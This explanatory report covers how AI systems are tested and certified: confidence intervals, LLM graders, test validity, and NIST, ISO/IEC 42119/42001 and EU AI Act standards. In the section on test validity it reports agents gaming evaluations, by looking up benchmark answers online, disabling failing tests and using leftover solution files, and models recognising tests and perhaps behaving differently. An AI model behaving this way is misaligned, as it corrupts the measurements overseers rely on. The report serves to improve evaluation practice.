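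*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers from Britain, Australia and the European Union changed one setting at a time to find out which settings matter most. They gave two open models ten attempts at each of a set of cybersecurity puzzles from two benchmarks, the 79-task Intercode and the harder, 40-task Cybench. They varied the temperature, the instructions, the tools and the limit on how much text the agent could process.

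Most of the changes had less effect than the testers expected. The choice of benchmark mattered far more: Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench. Doubling the text limit hardly helped. Removing one of the agents' programming tools reduced success only slightly, because the agents found ways to work without it, though this used many times more text. Two alternative sets of instructions lowered Model E's score on Intercode to 62% and 63%, but instructions had no significant effect in a statistical analysis of all the variations together.

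As temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suspect that Model F's other sampling settings, which excluded unlikely words, had already limited the randomness. If so, a report that gives the temperature but not the other settings can mislead. In a separate test on fraud and data leakage, South Korea found that temperature made no significant difference to another model. These results don't support a general rule about which settings testers can safely ignore.

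The testers also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one puzzle referred to "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this caused four failures in ten attempts. In another puzzle, which both agents failed every time, an agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed cases and 13% of Model E's. Anyone who compared the two models' failure rates without reading the transcripts would partly have been comparing how often each model ran into faulty tests.

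### How much could be chance

Even a perfectly repeated test will give different results on different samples of requests. A confidence interval expresses how large that effect could be. If a tester finds a failure rate p in n decisions, a good formula for a 95% interval when failures are rare is the Wilson interval:

limits = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For six wrong payments in 2,000 decisions, p is 0.003 and the interval runs from about 0.14% to 0.65%. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. Over 200,000 decisions a year, these limits correspond to roughly 280 and 1,300 wrong payments, so the estimate of 600 is imprecise.

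If the vendor's 0.2% came from two wrong payments in 1,000 decisions, its interval is 0.05% to 0.73%. That range contains the retailer's entire interval, so the vendor's figure is almost no reason to switch.

The retailer should be equally careful about its own progress. Wrong payments fell from 14 to six after the repairs, but if the repairs had done nothing, chance would still produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in nine. The retailer removed the cause of nine of the original 14 wrong payments, which is a better reason to believe in the improvement.

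Passing the test also doesn't show that the agent's true rate of wrong payments is below the 0.5% limit, because the interval extends to 0.65%. The tester needs more data to show that. For example, 15 wrong payments in 5,000 decisions is the same 0.3% rate, but the upper end of the interval would be just under 0.5%.

When a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. No hidden instruction in 300 documents fooled the refund agent, but up to about 1% of such documents might. The chaos tests broke the connected software in only 20 ways, so the failure rate there could be as high as about 15%. For red teaming, the rule somewhat understates how high the failure rate could be, because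 it covers only attacks like those the testers tried.

All these formulas assume that the decisions are independent. If the 2,000 decisions had come from 200 requests run ten times each, the tester would have learned a lot about those 200 requests but much less about the others that customers might send, so the interval should be wider. A February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends generalised linear mixed models for such data. These can separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. NIST tried them on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases the mixed models measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

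Intervals of this kind don't cover mistakes in the method. In the maths exercise, the American team reported a margin of 0.5 points either way, but Singapore's first score for the same model was 6.5 points lower.

### When the grader makes mistakes

In the refund test, staff agreed on the right answers beforehand. If a tester has a language model mark the decisions instead, the model will miss some failures and wrongly flag some correct decisions. When failures are rare, the wrong flags are more dangerous, because there are many more correct decisions for the model to misjudge.

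Suppose the automated grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.2% of correct decisions. If it flags 0.3% of all decisions, then:

corrected rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (0.003 − 0.002) ÷ (0.9 − 0.002) ≈ 0.11%

A false-flag rate of 0.2% would produce about four false alarms in 2,000 decisions. About two of the six flags would then be genuine, so the vendor's uncorrected rate of 0.2% would no longer look better than the rate for the retailer's agent.

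The correction depends on accurate estimates of the two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate them from a calibration set, a sample marked by both people and the language model, and how to include the uncertainty from that sample in the final interval. For the refund agent, this uncertainty would be large. If the calibration set contained 500 correct decisions and the grader wrongly flagged one of them, the estimated false-flag rate would be 0.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.04% to 1.1%. If the false-flag rate were 0.04%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.29%. If it were above 0.3%, the formula would give a negative number, which means only that false alarms could account for every flag.

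Six flags are few enough for people to review them all. Here, reviewers confirm that all six were wrong payments, and the answers staff agreed on beforehand show no others, so the rate remains 0.3%. Without those answers, someone would also have to check a sample of the decisions the grader passed, because reviewing flags can't reveal failures the grader missed.

Real graders can be much worse than the one in the invented example. In the fraud and data-leakage part of their exercise, Seah and colleagues had two language models and human annotators grade the same agents' behaviour in nine languages, on 156 tasks per language. One model disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the people. In some cases, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification. People marked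 this as a failure, but some of the automated graders marked it as a pass. For Mandarin Chinese, however, both models were stricter than the people, so a comparison of the agents' results between languages would partly have reflected differences in grading.

Singapore and South Korea did better by replacing general questions with narrow ones. They gave each task 5 to 15 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the agent disclosed a password in an email. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they disagreed with the automated grader on 6% or 7% of the correctness scores and 18% of the safety scores. The grader often counted looking at sensitive data as a violation even though the agent had disclosed nothing. With error rates of this size, a tester can still distinguish a 35% success rate from a 57% one, but can't measure a failure rate of 0.3% from the automated scores alone.

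Using the same grader for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. For example, two refund agents might each make 0.3% wrong payments, all of which the grader catches. If the grader also wrongly flags 0.1% of the first agent's correct decisions and 0.4% of the second's, because the second writes curt explanations, their measured error rates will be about 0.4% and 0.7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore says testers must justify using a shared calibration set, and recommends checking whether the grader's accuracy differs between the systems. When two systems perform similarly, even a modest remaining bias can rank the wrong one first.

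### Whether the test measures the right thing

Two testers can agree perfectly while measuring something of little interest. Researchers call a test valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and say it has external validity if its results also hold outside the test.

The refund test counts a payment as wrong if two experienced employees would have refused the claim. A payment made on a forged receipt good enough to fool both of them therefore counts as correct. The 0.3% rate is a fair estimate of the agent's ordinary mistakes, but it leaves out the most skilful fraud. It would not be comparable with the vendor's rate if the vendor had used confirmed fraud cases to decide which payments were wrong.

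Leaked test items can also distort comparisons. A model that was trained on a benchmark's questions may score higher than it would on unseen ones, and the questions in public benchmarks are easy to find. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data they have not had access to before, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

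A company can also contaminate its own test by adjusting its system until the system passes. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in getting the best performance from a model. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, keeping 20% to 30% for the final score, and setting aside a handful for early experiments. This is why the refund agent's retest needed fresh requests. The vendor's 0.2% would mean very little if its engineers had spent a month improving their instructions on the same 1,000 requests.

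Agents have more ways to cheat because they can look things up. Models have searched for benchmark answers online, disabled tests they were failing and found solution files left in the testing environment. The refund agent could cheat just as easily if the tester copied the order database without removing the column of staff decisions on past claims. It would then appear nearly perfect, and the tester could find out why only by checking the log of its database queries.

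A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In the joint exercise, one agent followed an instruction to invent a false identity and apply for an American social security number, then added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to recognise that its surroundings were artificial. This was easy to recognise because the test data contained email addresses such as bob@example.com and impossible phone numbers. Singapore and South Korea later used more realistic data and gave the agents a simulated user to talk to. The simulated user was another language model, and it sometimes invented details that misled the agent.

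Models seem to be detecting tests more often. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports more signs than before that the model had detected it was being evaluated. The network asks testers to report, alongside the score, any remarks the model makes about being tested. But a model can also detect a test without mentioning it, and measuring that is still an open research problem. This particularly undermines comparisons between old and new models, because a new model that fails half as often may be safer or may be better at detecting tests.

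After the refund agent launches, staff can partly check for this problem by reviewing a random sample of its decisions for real customers. If the wrong-payment rate is about the same as in the test, the agent probably didn't score better because it recognized the test. A much higher rate would be a reason to distrust the test, though a change in customers' requests could also explain it. This check is much less useful for rare and serious failures, the ones a retailer most wants to find before launch.

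### NIST's guidance and the ISO/IEC 42119 series

Most official guidance on these matters is new, voluntary or unfinished. NIST released the main American document, AI 800-2, as a draft in January 2026. The accompanying announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the work into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers the US government, NIST advises testers to give confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims and take care with internet access. Comments closed on 31 March, and the network's guidance still cited the draft in July.

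Researchers at Princeton University objected in their comments that the draft concentrates on what models can do. They called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" as an objective and want reliability to be a separate one. The cybersecurity exercise partly supports this view, because for 57% of the Intercode puzzles, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. An average over ten attempts doesn't show whether an agent always fails on the same few requests, which a retailer could send to staff, or fails unpredictably on any of them.

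The network based its own guidance on NIST's draft and wrote it mainly for outside testers. Testers who follow it keep full logs and record the model version, the host, the code and every relevant setting, which would give the retailer most of what it needs to interpret the vendor's 0.2%. But the guidance covers only automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities, and leaves out red teaming and the interpretation of results. It refers testers of agents to other documents for the additional difficulties. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will address agents next.

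Full reporting has drawbacks. According to a summary in the same British announcement, Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible about the purpose and method of a test, while withholding dangerous material and anything that would contaminate future tests. If a tester publishes all 2,000 refund requests, everyone can check the result, but those requests become useless for the next test. The tester would avoid most of the damage by publishing the method and a few examples and letting another tester inspect the rest in confidence.

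NIST has also begun work on kinds of testing that benchmarks don't cover. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's draft of AI 200-2, a four-stage method for organisations to build customised assessments, which was open for comment until 6 October 2026. A customised assessment is more likely to be valid for the company that designs it, but its results are harder to compare with anyone else's. In November, NIST published a second draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. It is open for comment until 22 February.

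The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. ISO (2025) published Part 2, an overview, as a technical specification in November 2025. It applies ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an existing series on software testing, to AI systems, and has testers choose their methods based on the risks they identify. This is a sound way to plan a test, but two testers could both follow Part 2, identify different risks in the same refund agent and produce scores that can't be compared.

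Other parts may eventually narrow the choice. ISO (2026) has a late draft of Part 3, on verification and validation, which includes formal methods (mathematical proofs about how software behaves), simulation and evaluation. Part 7 will cover red teaming, including its terminology and how to plan and carry it out. ISO registered that project in April 2025, and it was still under development in January 2026, according to *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) by SGS, a company that sells testing and certification. Until such a standard exists, a buyer who receives two red-team reports has to work out how the attackers' time, access and methods differed, and many reports won't contain enough detail to do so.

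## What do the existing standards and schemes require?

Good guidance on testing makes little difference unless companies have a reason to follow it. Five general schemes could give them one: ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI, Singapore's AI Verify, and the European Union's AI Act with its supporting technical standards. All five involve some kind of testing, but a company can satisfy most of them without having an outsider test its AI system. None currently sets a maximum failure rate that would apply to a refund agent.

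| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI RMF | STAR for AI | AI Verify | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | International standards organisations | US government agency | Non-profit industry association | Singapore's IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation | EU lawmakers; the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write the standards |
| What it assesses | How an organisation manages AI | How an organisation manages the risks of its AI | Controls, mainly for security, across the AI supply chain | A company's processes and one system's test results | The system, its documentation and its provider's quality management |
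| Certification | Yes | No | Yes, or self-assessment | No | Mostly the provider's own declaration; an outside body in some cases |
| Pass marks for behaviour | None | None | None | None; the company sets its own | None; accuracy must be "appropriate" |
| Technical detail | Low | Moderate | High | Moderate, with test software | Low in the Act; the standards should add more |
| Revision | Probably every five years | Every few years | Unknown | No fixed cycle | Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026; most standards are still drafts |

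The first three columns draw largely on a comparison by Trout and colleagues. Three of them work for AIUC, which owns a competing scheme, AIUC-1, but the comparison lists that scheme's disadvantages as well as its strengths. The comparison is right about the main point. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no error limits, and NIST states that its framework does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. But the comparison underrates ISO/IEC 42001 on one point and overrates STAR for AI on another, and both points matter for how the schemes deal with a real failure.

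### An invented answer

Suppose the retailer's refund agent also answers questions about returns. A customer asks how long she has to send back a mattress, and the agent replies that she has 90 days, although the policy gives her 30. Nobody tricked the agent into this error; the model produced a plausible but false answer, which developers call hallucination. In a test of 1,000 such questions, the agent invents 50 answers, a rate of 5%. If it answers 100,000 questions a year at that rate, it will misinform about 5,000 customers.

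An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 might never query the agent. The standard requires a company to decide which of its activities the management system covers, assess the risks and likely effects of its AI, and choose controls. Annex A lists 38 controls, and the company must justify any it omits. The certifier then checks whether the company meets the standard's requirements and follows its own procedures. Trout and colleagues point out that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 23894, its companion on risk management, mentions hallucinations. The closest control, 6.2.4, requires the company to define and document how it verifies and validates its systems.

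Annex B of the standard has guidance on every control, so Trout and colleagues are harsh to say that this one comes with no further guidance. For this control, the annex suggests that companies consider their testing methods, how well the test data represent the intended use, the criteria for release and acceptable error rates. A retailer that followed this advice would have a decent test plan, but the retailer would have chosen every number in it.

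The auditor would therefore examine the plan, the acceptance criteria, the results and a record of who approved the launch. If the retailer had set a limit of 1%, measured 5% and launched anyway without explanation, the auditor should find that it broke its own rules. If it had set the limit at 10%, the agent could misinform 5,000 customers a year while the retailer held a valid certificate. A good auditor might ask whether the retailer had considered the effect on those customers, since the standard also requires an impact assessment. But the standard sets no figure that the auditor could use to overrule the retailer's choice.

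NIST's generative AI profile, a 2024 supplement to the AI RMF, lists 12 risks, including "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated falsehoods. The profile recommends that companies check the sources and citations in a system's outputs before and after deployment, and avoid judging a system from anecdotes. A retailer that followed this advice would probably discover the 5%. It would then decide for itself whether 5% was acceptable, and nobody would issue or refuse a certificate. A vendor that advertises its agent as "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" is making a claim about its own work, so a buyer should ask to see the measurements.

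STAR for AI has far more technical detail. Its AI Controls Matrix contains 243 control objectives in 18 areas and is mainly concerned with cybersecurity. Trout and colleagues found none specifically about hallucinations, but a general control on validating outputs, AIS-09, covers them. The retailer might satisfy it with a filter that compares each answer with the returns policy before the customer sees it. The assessor would want evidence that the filter exists and runs. The retailer would still have the control in place even if the 5% were the rate of invented answers that get past the filter.

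A reader also has to check what kind of STAR entry a company has. Trout and colleagues describe the scheme as an auditable standard with certification, but only its higher level fits that description. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about itself and publishes the answers in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry. For the mattress question, a Level 1 entry might contain little more than the retailer's statement that it validates outputs.

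AI Verify is the most likely of these four to produce the 5% figure itself. Launched by IMDA in 2022, it combines process checks, in which a company documents what it has done under 11 principles such as transparency and robustness, with technical tests that the company runs using free software. The original software was for conventional models that classify things or predict numbers. For products built on language models, Singapore has added a second toolkit, Project Moonshot, and the Starter Kit, which covers inaccuracy. A retailer that followed the Starter Kit would put its 1,000 questions to the agent and get the 5% figure.

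The retailer would compare the result with a threshold it had set in advance. AI Verify has no official pass mark, so the retailer could choose a lenient threshold, and a company can't fail AI Verify as it can fail an audit. IMDA designed AI Verify to let companies demonstrate their claims about their systems, and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. If the retailer agrees to share the report, an outsider would learn much more from a measured rate of 5% than from a certificate that gives no rate.

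An agent that often invents answers could therefore pass all four. Of the schemes Trout and colleagues compare, only AIUC-1 makes certification depend on meeting benchmarks in standardised tests.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

Unlike the other schemes, the AI Act is a law, so a company within its scope can't opt out. How much it requires depends on how the AI is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk uses, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides whether somebody can get a loan. Software that answers questions about mattresses isn't among them and is unlikely to qualify as high-risk.

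If the retailer opened a French website, it would have to make clear to customers that they were dealing with an AI system. It would not need a conformity assessment under the Act, and the Act would put no limit on how often the agent could be wrong about the returns policy. French consumer law would still apply to what the agent told people.

By contrast, a bank that sells an AI system for deciding who gets credit is the system's provider, so it must manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. It must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured this. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself and signs a declaration. An independent body must assess some biometric systems and many products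 that already need outside approval.

If this system invented facts about 5% of applicants, the bank would have to account for that in its accuracy testing and documentation. It would also have to defend 5% as "appropriate" if the authorities investigated. The Act requires more than the other four schemes because it obliges the provider to give its customers performance information. But the provider still makes the first judgement about what is good enough.

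None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The main current dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

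| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, for example on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models and for the outside bodies that will assess some high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for certain systems that were on the market before August |
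| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

A vendor that claims in December 2026 to have "passed the AI Act's high-risk assessment" may sensibly have prepared early, but the law doesn't yet require that assessment from anyone.

### The unfinished European standards

The standards matter because the Act uses words like "appropriate". The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to turn the Act's requirements into technical ones. Once they publish a standard, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the law, as its *General FAQ* explains, and if so has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities presume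 that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can use another method but has to show that it is adequate.

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one that August. In October 2025 they adopted an exceptional procedure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the public consultation on a draft goes well, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version, which their AI committee starts preparing straight after publication. Companies get a usable standard sooner, but they may build their procedures around the first edition while the committee is already working on the second.

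By late October 2026 there was one harmonised standard, EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). A provider that followed the published standard in August did not yet have the presumption of conformity.

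EN 18286 covers governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything", which is a large claim for a standard with that scope. The standard supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires a provider to have a quality management system, including procedures for testing. A bank that follows EN 18286 can expect the authorities to presume that its quality management system meets Article 17. That presumption doesn't cover how often the bank's credit system invents facts, because accuracy comes under a separate article.

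The accuracy standard, prEN 18229-4, is still a draft ("pr" marks a European standard that isn't final). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the standard's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector. Because the scope is so wide, the standard is more likely to specify how to choose, measure and report accuracy than to set one error rate for both banks and hospitals. A common method would still make it much easier to compare two providers' declarations.

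Many of the other standards are unfinished too. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office, lists standards for risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and the conformity assessment framework as under development. The Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the one the retailer rents. It refers companies to a code of practice, which European Parliament Research notes cannot provide a presumption of conformity.

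ISO/IEC 42001 is finished, but it isn't a harmonised standard under the Act, so a certificate for it may help a provider organise its evidence but creates no presumption of conformity. The same data sheet shows that ISO/IEC had published 44 AI standards and had 48 more in progress. The published ones include ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against 42001. Guidance on the risks of generative AI, on the quality of its output and on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems was still in progress, and it may cover some of what the ISO family now omits about invented answers.

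### Managing a system and measuring it

Most of these schemes' requirements concern how a company manages its AI, and there are good reasons for this. Systems change after a test, and complaints about invented answers can go unread. A management-system standard is meant to make someone responsible for noticing both. It also covers a company with 40 AI systems as easily as a company with one, and a hospital and a furniture shop can use the same text.

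Such a standard also stays up to date for longer. Trout and colleagues point out that standards bodies can either revise an AI standard's specific requirements as fast as the technology changes or keep them so abstract that they offer little guidance. They cite evidence that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, it would double 15 times between editions of a standard revised every five years. A requirement to define and document how the company tests its systems will still make sense after that, but a list of 500 attacks that an agent must resist probably won't.

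Two retailers could both hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if one's agent invents 0.1% of its answers and the other's invents 5%. That may be tolerable for a regulator who wants to know whether companies have someone in charge, but it makes the certificate nearly useless to a customer choosing between the two agents.

More technical detail doesn't solve this by itself. Trout and colleagues use the analogy of a car inspection, in which an inspector can check that the car has brakes or measure whether it stops within a certain distance. Under a management standard, the inspector would instead check that the manufacturer has a sound procedure for choosing and testing brakes. STAR for AI lists detailed technical controls, which is like specifying the brakes. It requires more of engineers than ISO/IEC 42001 does, and its controls may well make systems safer, but it doesn't set a required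 level of performance, as a maximum stopping distance would for a car.

A performance-based standard sets a level of performance that the system must reach, so a company can less easily pass on its paperwork. In its pure form, the standard lets engineers choose how to reach that level. The retailer could reduce invented answers with a better model, a filter, or a rule that the agent may only quote the policy word for word. Any of these would meet the standard if the measured rate of invented answers fell far enough.

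Somebody then has to choose the pass mark, which is hard because the acceptable error rate depends on the use. An agent that invents 1% of its answers might be acceptable for recommending cushion colours but dangerous for explaining drug doses. A single pass mark would be too strict for some uses or too lax for others, and setting a separate one for every use would take a lot of work. Companies will also train for the test once a certificate depends on it. And a model could pass at one institute and fail at another, since Singapore's and South Korea's scores for the same models were far apart.

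Performance tests also don't cover how the company is run, and they are expensive to keep current. Trout and colleagues concede that AIUC-1, with its quarterly tests and revisions, is more rigid and burdensome than the ISO standards, and that its requirements keep changing. A company that passed in March may face different requirements in June.

The two approaches would also give a company different things to show in court. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to pay more attention to the NIST AI RMF than to ISO/IEC 42001, because courts have tended to do this in cybersecurity, apparently preferring free documents from a public body. They also think that certification will almost never settle a negligence case. American courts often weigh the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would prevent, an idea known as the Hand formula. A company looks negligent if

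cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a better filter would cost the retailer $30,000 a year and prevent 4,000 of the 5,000 invented answers, each of which costs a customer $10 on average. The filter would prevent $40,000 of harm, so leaving it out looks careless. The figure of 4,000 has to come from a performance test. Records from a management system show whether the retailer knew about the problem and what it did next, which a court may also care about. Trout and colleagues expect such records to help insurers defend their customers, but a record that a manager read the 5% figure and signed the launch approval anyway could hurt the customer's case.

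The retailer should probably measure the agent first, then use a management standard to make sure that somebody keeps measuring it. A scheme could support this without setting a universal pass mark. It could require every company to measure invented answers by a common method and disclose the rate, much as the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy. A hospital could then refuse any agent with a rate above 0.1%, while a furniture shop could accept 1%.

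## Why have the schemes not converged?

The five schemes have no common method for measuring invented answers, although one that left the pass mark to each buyer would not be hard to write down. Some of the reasons for this are good, but other obstacles persist mainly because nobody gains enough by removing them.

### Different laws and different buyers

New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, in which the auditor calculates how often a tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool shortlists 40% of men and 30% of women, the audit centers on those two rates. An assessor under the EU AI Act would examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation, where the same rates would be one item among many.

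*AI assessments*, a paper by the accountancy body ACCA and the accounting firm EY, finds that such rules differ even when lawmakers want the same thing. For example, New York, Colorado and Illinois have all passed laws on bias in hiring tools, but Colorado's and Illinois's requirements for measuring bias differ from New York's.

One country can have several sets of requirements. Britain's communications, data protection, competition and financial services regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *AI Assurance* (2025) describes evidence that might help each of them. If the furniture retailer's agent wrongly told British shoppers that they had 90 days to return a mattress, and this was likely to affect what they bought, it could be an unfair commercial practice under consumer law, even if another company had built the agent. The competition regulator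 would therefore want to know about the 5% rate of invented answers. The data protection regulator would care more about the customer's address that the red team extracted. If the retailer also sold furniture on credit, the financial regulator would ask whether borrowers got fair outcomes.

The regulators' audit specialists are still working through these differences. They spent a session in November 2025 comparing their legal powers, according to DRCF (2026).

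Assessors build their services around the laws that worry their clients. For *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), the DRCF interviewed British companies that sell AI assurance. These companies were prioritizing foreign rules such as the EU AI Act, and needed to do more work before they could offer assurance for Britain's own rules on online safety and digital markets.

### The same words in different senses

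ACCA and EY divide assessments into three types. For the refund agent, a governance assessment would look at whether the retailer had suitable policies and people. A conformity assessment would check the agent against a law, regulation or standard. A performance assessment would measure results such as its 0.3% rate of wrong payments. The types overlap, since an audit against ISO/IEC 42001 covers both governance and conformity.

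ACCA and EY's categories are a useful way to sort the market, but they also add to the confusion. They include legal compliance in conformity assessment, while ISO/IEC exclude it. A retailer that ordered a "conformity assessment" from two firms could therefore find that only one had checked legal compliance. "Audit" is also used inconsistently. The DRCF uses it for checks against laws, industry standards or internal policies, but ACCA and EY found that some people use it for any outside evaluation, including investigative journalism.

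*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published by DSIT, the British ministry responsible for AI, draws on a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Of these, 94% knew of performance testing, but only 61% knew of conformity assessments and 35% knew of red teaming. In interviews, people working on self-driving vehicles talked about "trustworthy" AI, recruiters about "ethical" AI, and people in finance about risk management.

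The qualities being tested are as hard to define as the methods for testing them. Resaro and Partnership on AI's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* gives the example of "explainability". Engineers asked for it may produce a saliency map, a picture of which parts of the input most affected the output, but their colleagues in governance may have wanted reasons they could give to a rejected applicant.

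Providers told the DRCF in interviews that there was no agreement on which services count as AI assurance. Their own services ranged from light advice to checks of a system's whole life cycle. Larger firms were more likely to carry out full technical audits, while smaller and less experienced ones often did a more hands-off review of governance. A retailer that asks for an "AI audit" may therefore get test results or comments on its policies, depending partly on the size of the firm it hires. The DRCF doesn't say how many providers it interviewed, so its findings don't show how common each kind of service is.

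### Unsettled methods and changing systems

Agreeing on terminology would not settle what to measure. Resaro and Partnership on AI note that testing a chatbot for fairness may mean looking for biased language, while testing an image-recognition system usually means comparing error rates between groups of people. Even a precise method may be a bad choice for a common one. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum study in which 38% of the AI governance tools reviewed mentioned, recommended or included faulty metrics that could cause harm.

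Careful testers also get different results. Institutes in Singapore and South Korea measured very different success rates for the same models, even after agreeing on the tasks and the main settings. A standards committee could adopt either institute's set-up, but would have no good way of knowing which better predicts how an agent will behave in a real office.

AI systems also change while committees deliberate. *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reported in March 2026 that formal ISO work on guidance for AI agents was still in early planning, although companies were adopting agents quickly. Pratt, who wrote the paper, wants voluntary frameworks to fill the gap. These include frameworks from Pratt's employer, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. Such frameworks may well be useful, but each new one adds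 to the number of schemes.

The same thing happens in research. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, compared 13 frameworks for auditing AI and found that they relied on documents and lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that agents require. They then built another framework, scored it on their own benchmark and rated it ready for continuous monitoring. They are probably right about the weakness of occasional audits, but their own benchmark is a poor test of whether others should adopt their framework.

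### Secrets and business models

A common method is only useful if assessors can get the evidence it requires. The DRCF's providers often struggled to see clients' systems and data, especially when another company had developed the system. Some clients didn't know that their models carried risks, and others worried that a review would delay a launch. Providers responded by placing staff in the client's team, working remotely, or having access written into the client's contract with the developer. These arrangements give assessors different evidence, so they use different methods.

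The UK government found that companies fear exposing trade secrets such as training data. They may also share too much and create a security risk, because they don't know exactly what an assessor needs. Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which let an outsider test a system without exposing confidential material. According to techUK, a British consortium started work in June 2026 on a list of the information that different kinds of assurance require. The list should make requests more consistent, but it won't oblige anyone to agree to them.

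Developers are also the largest group of assurance suppliers in Britain. DSIT counted 225 among the 524 companies in the market, compared with 84 assurance specialists. A developer that tests its own model has full access to it and little need for a method that outsiders could repeat.

A good set of tests is a commercial asset for a testing firm. If the firm published its attacks and scoring software, rivals could copy them and clients could tune their systems to pass. Firms can also gain a lot if others adopt their approach. AIUC has AIUC-1 to promote, and Resaro describes its own quality index after explaining what is wrong with AI assurance. SB 813, a California bill to create officially approved assessors, was sponsored by Fathom, which hoped to become one, according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis.

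These examples show that the firms have a commercial stake, but not that it has prevented agreement. A firm would welcome convergence on its own method, so commercial interest probably leads firms to propose competing versions of a common standard more than to oppose having one.

### Why so few companies buy independent assurance

Somebody has to pay for a common method, and there are still few customers to share the cost. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* (March 2026) examines why. It draws on a 2025 workshop and is part of a series based on consultations with interested groups and guided by a working group. It is therefore a well-organised account of informed opinion, not a measurement of sales.

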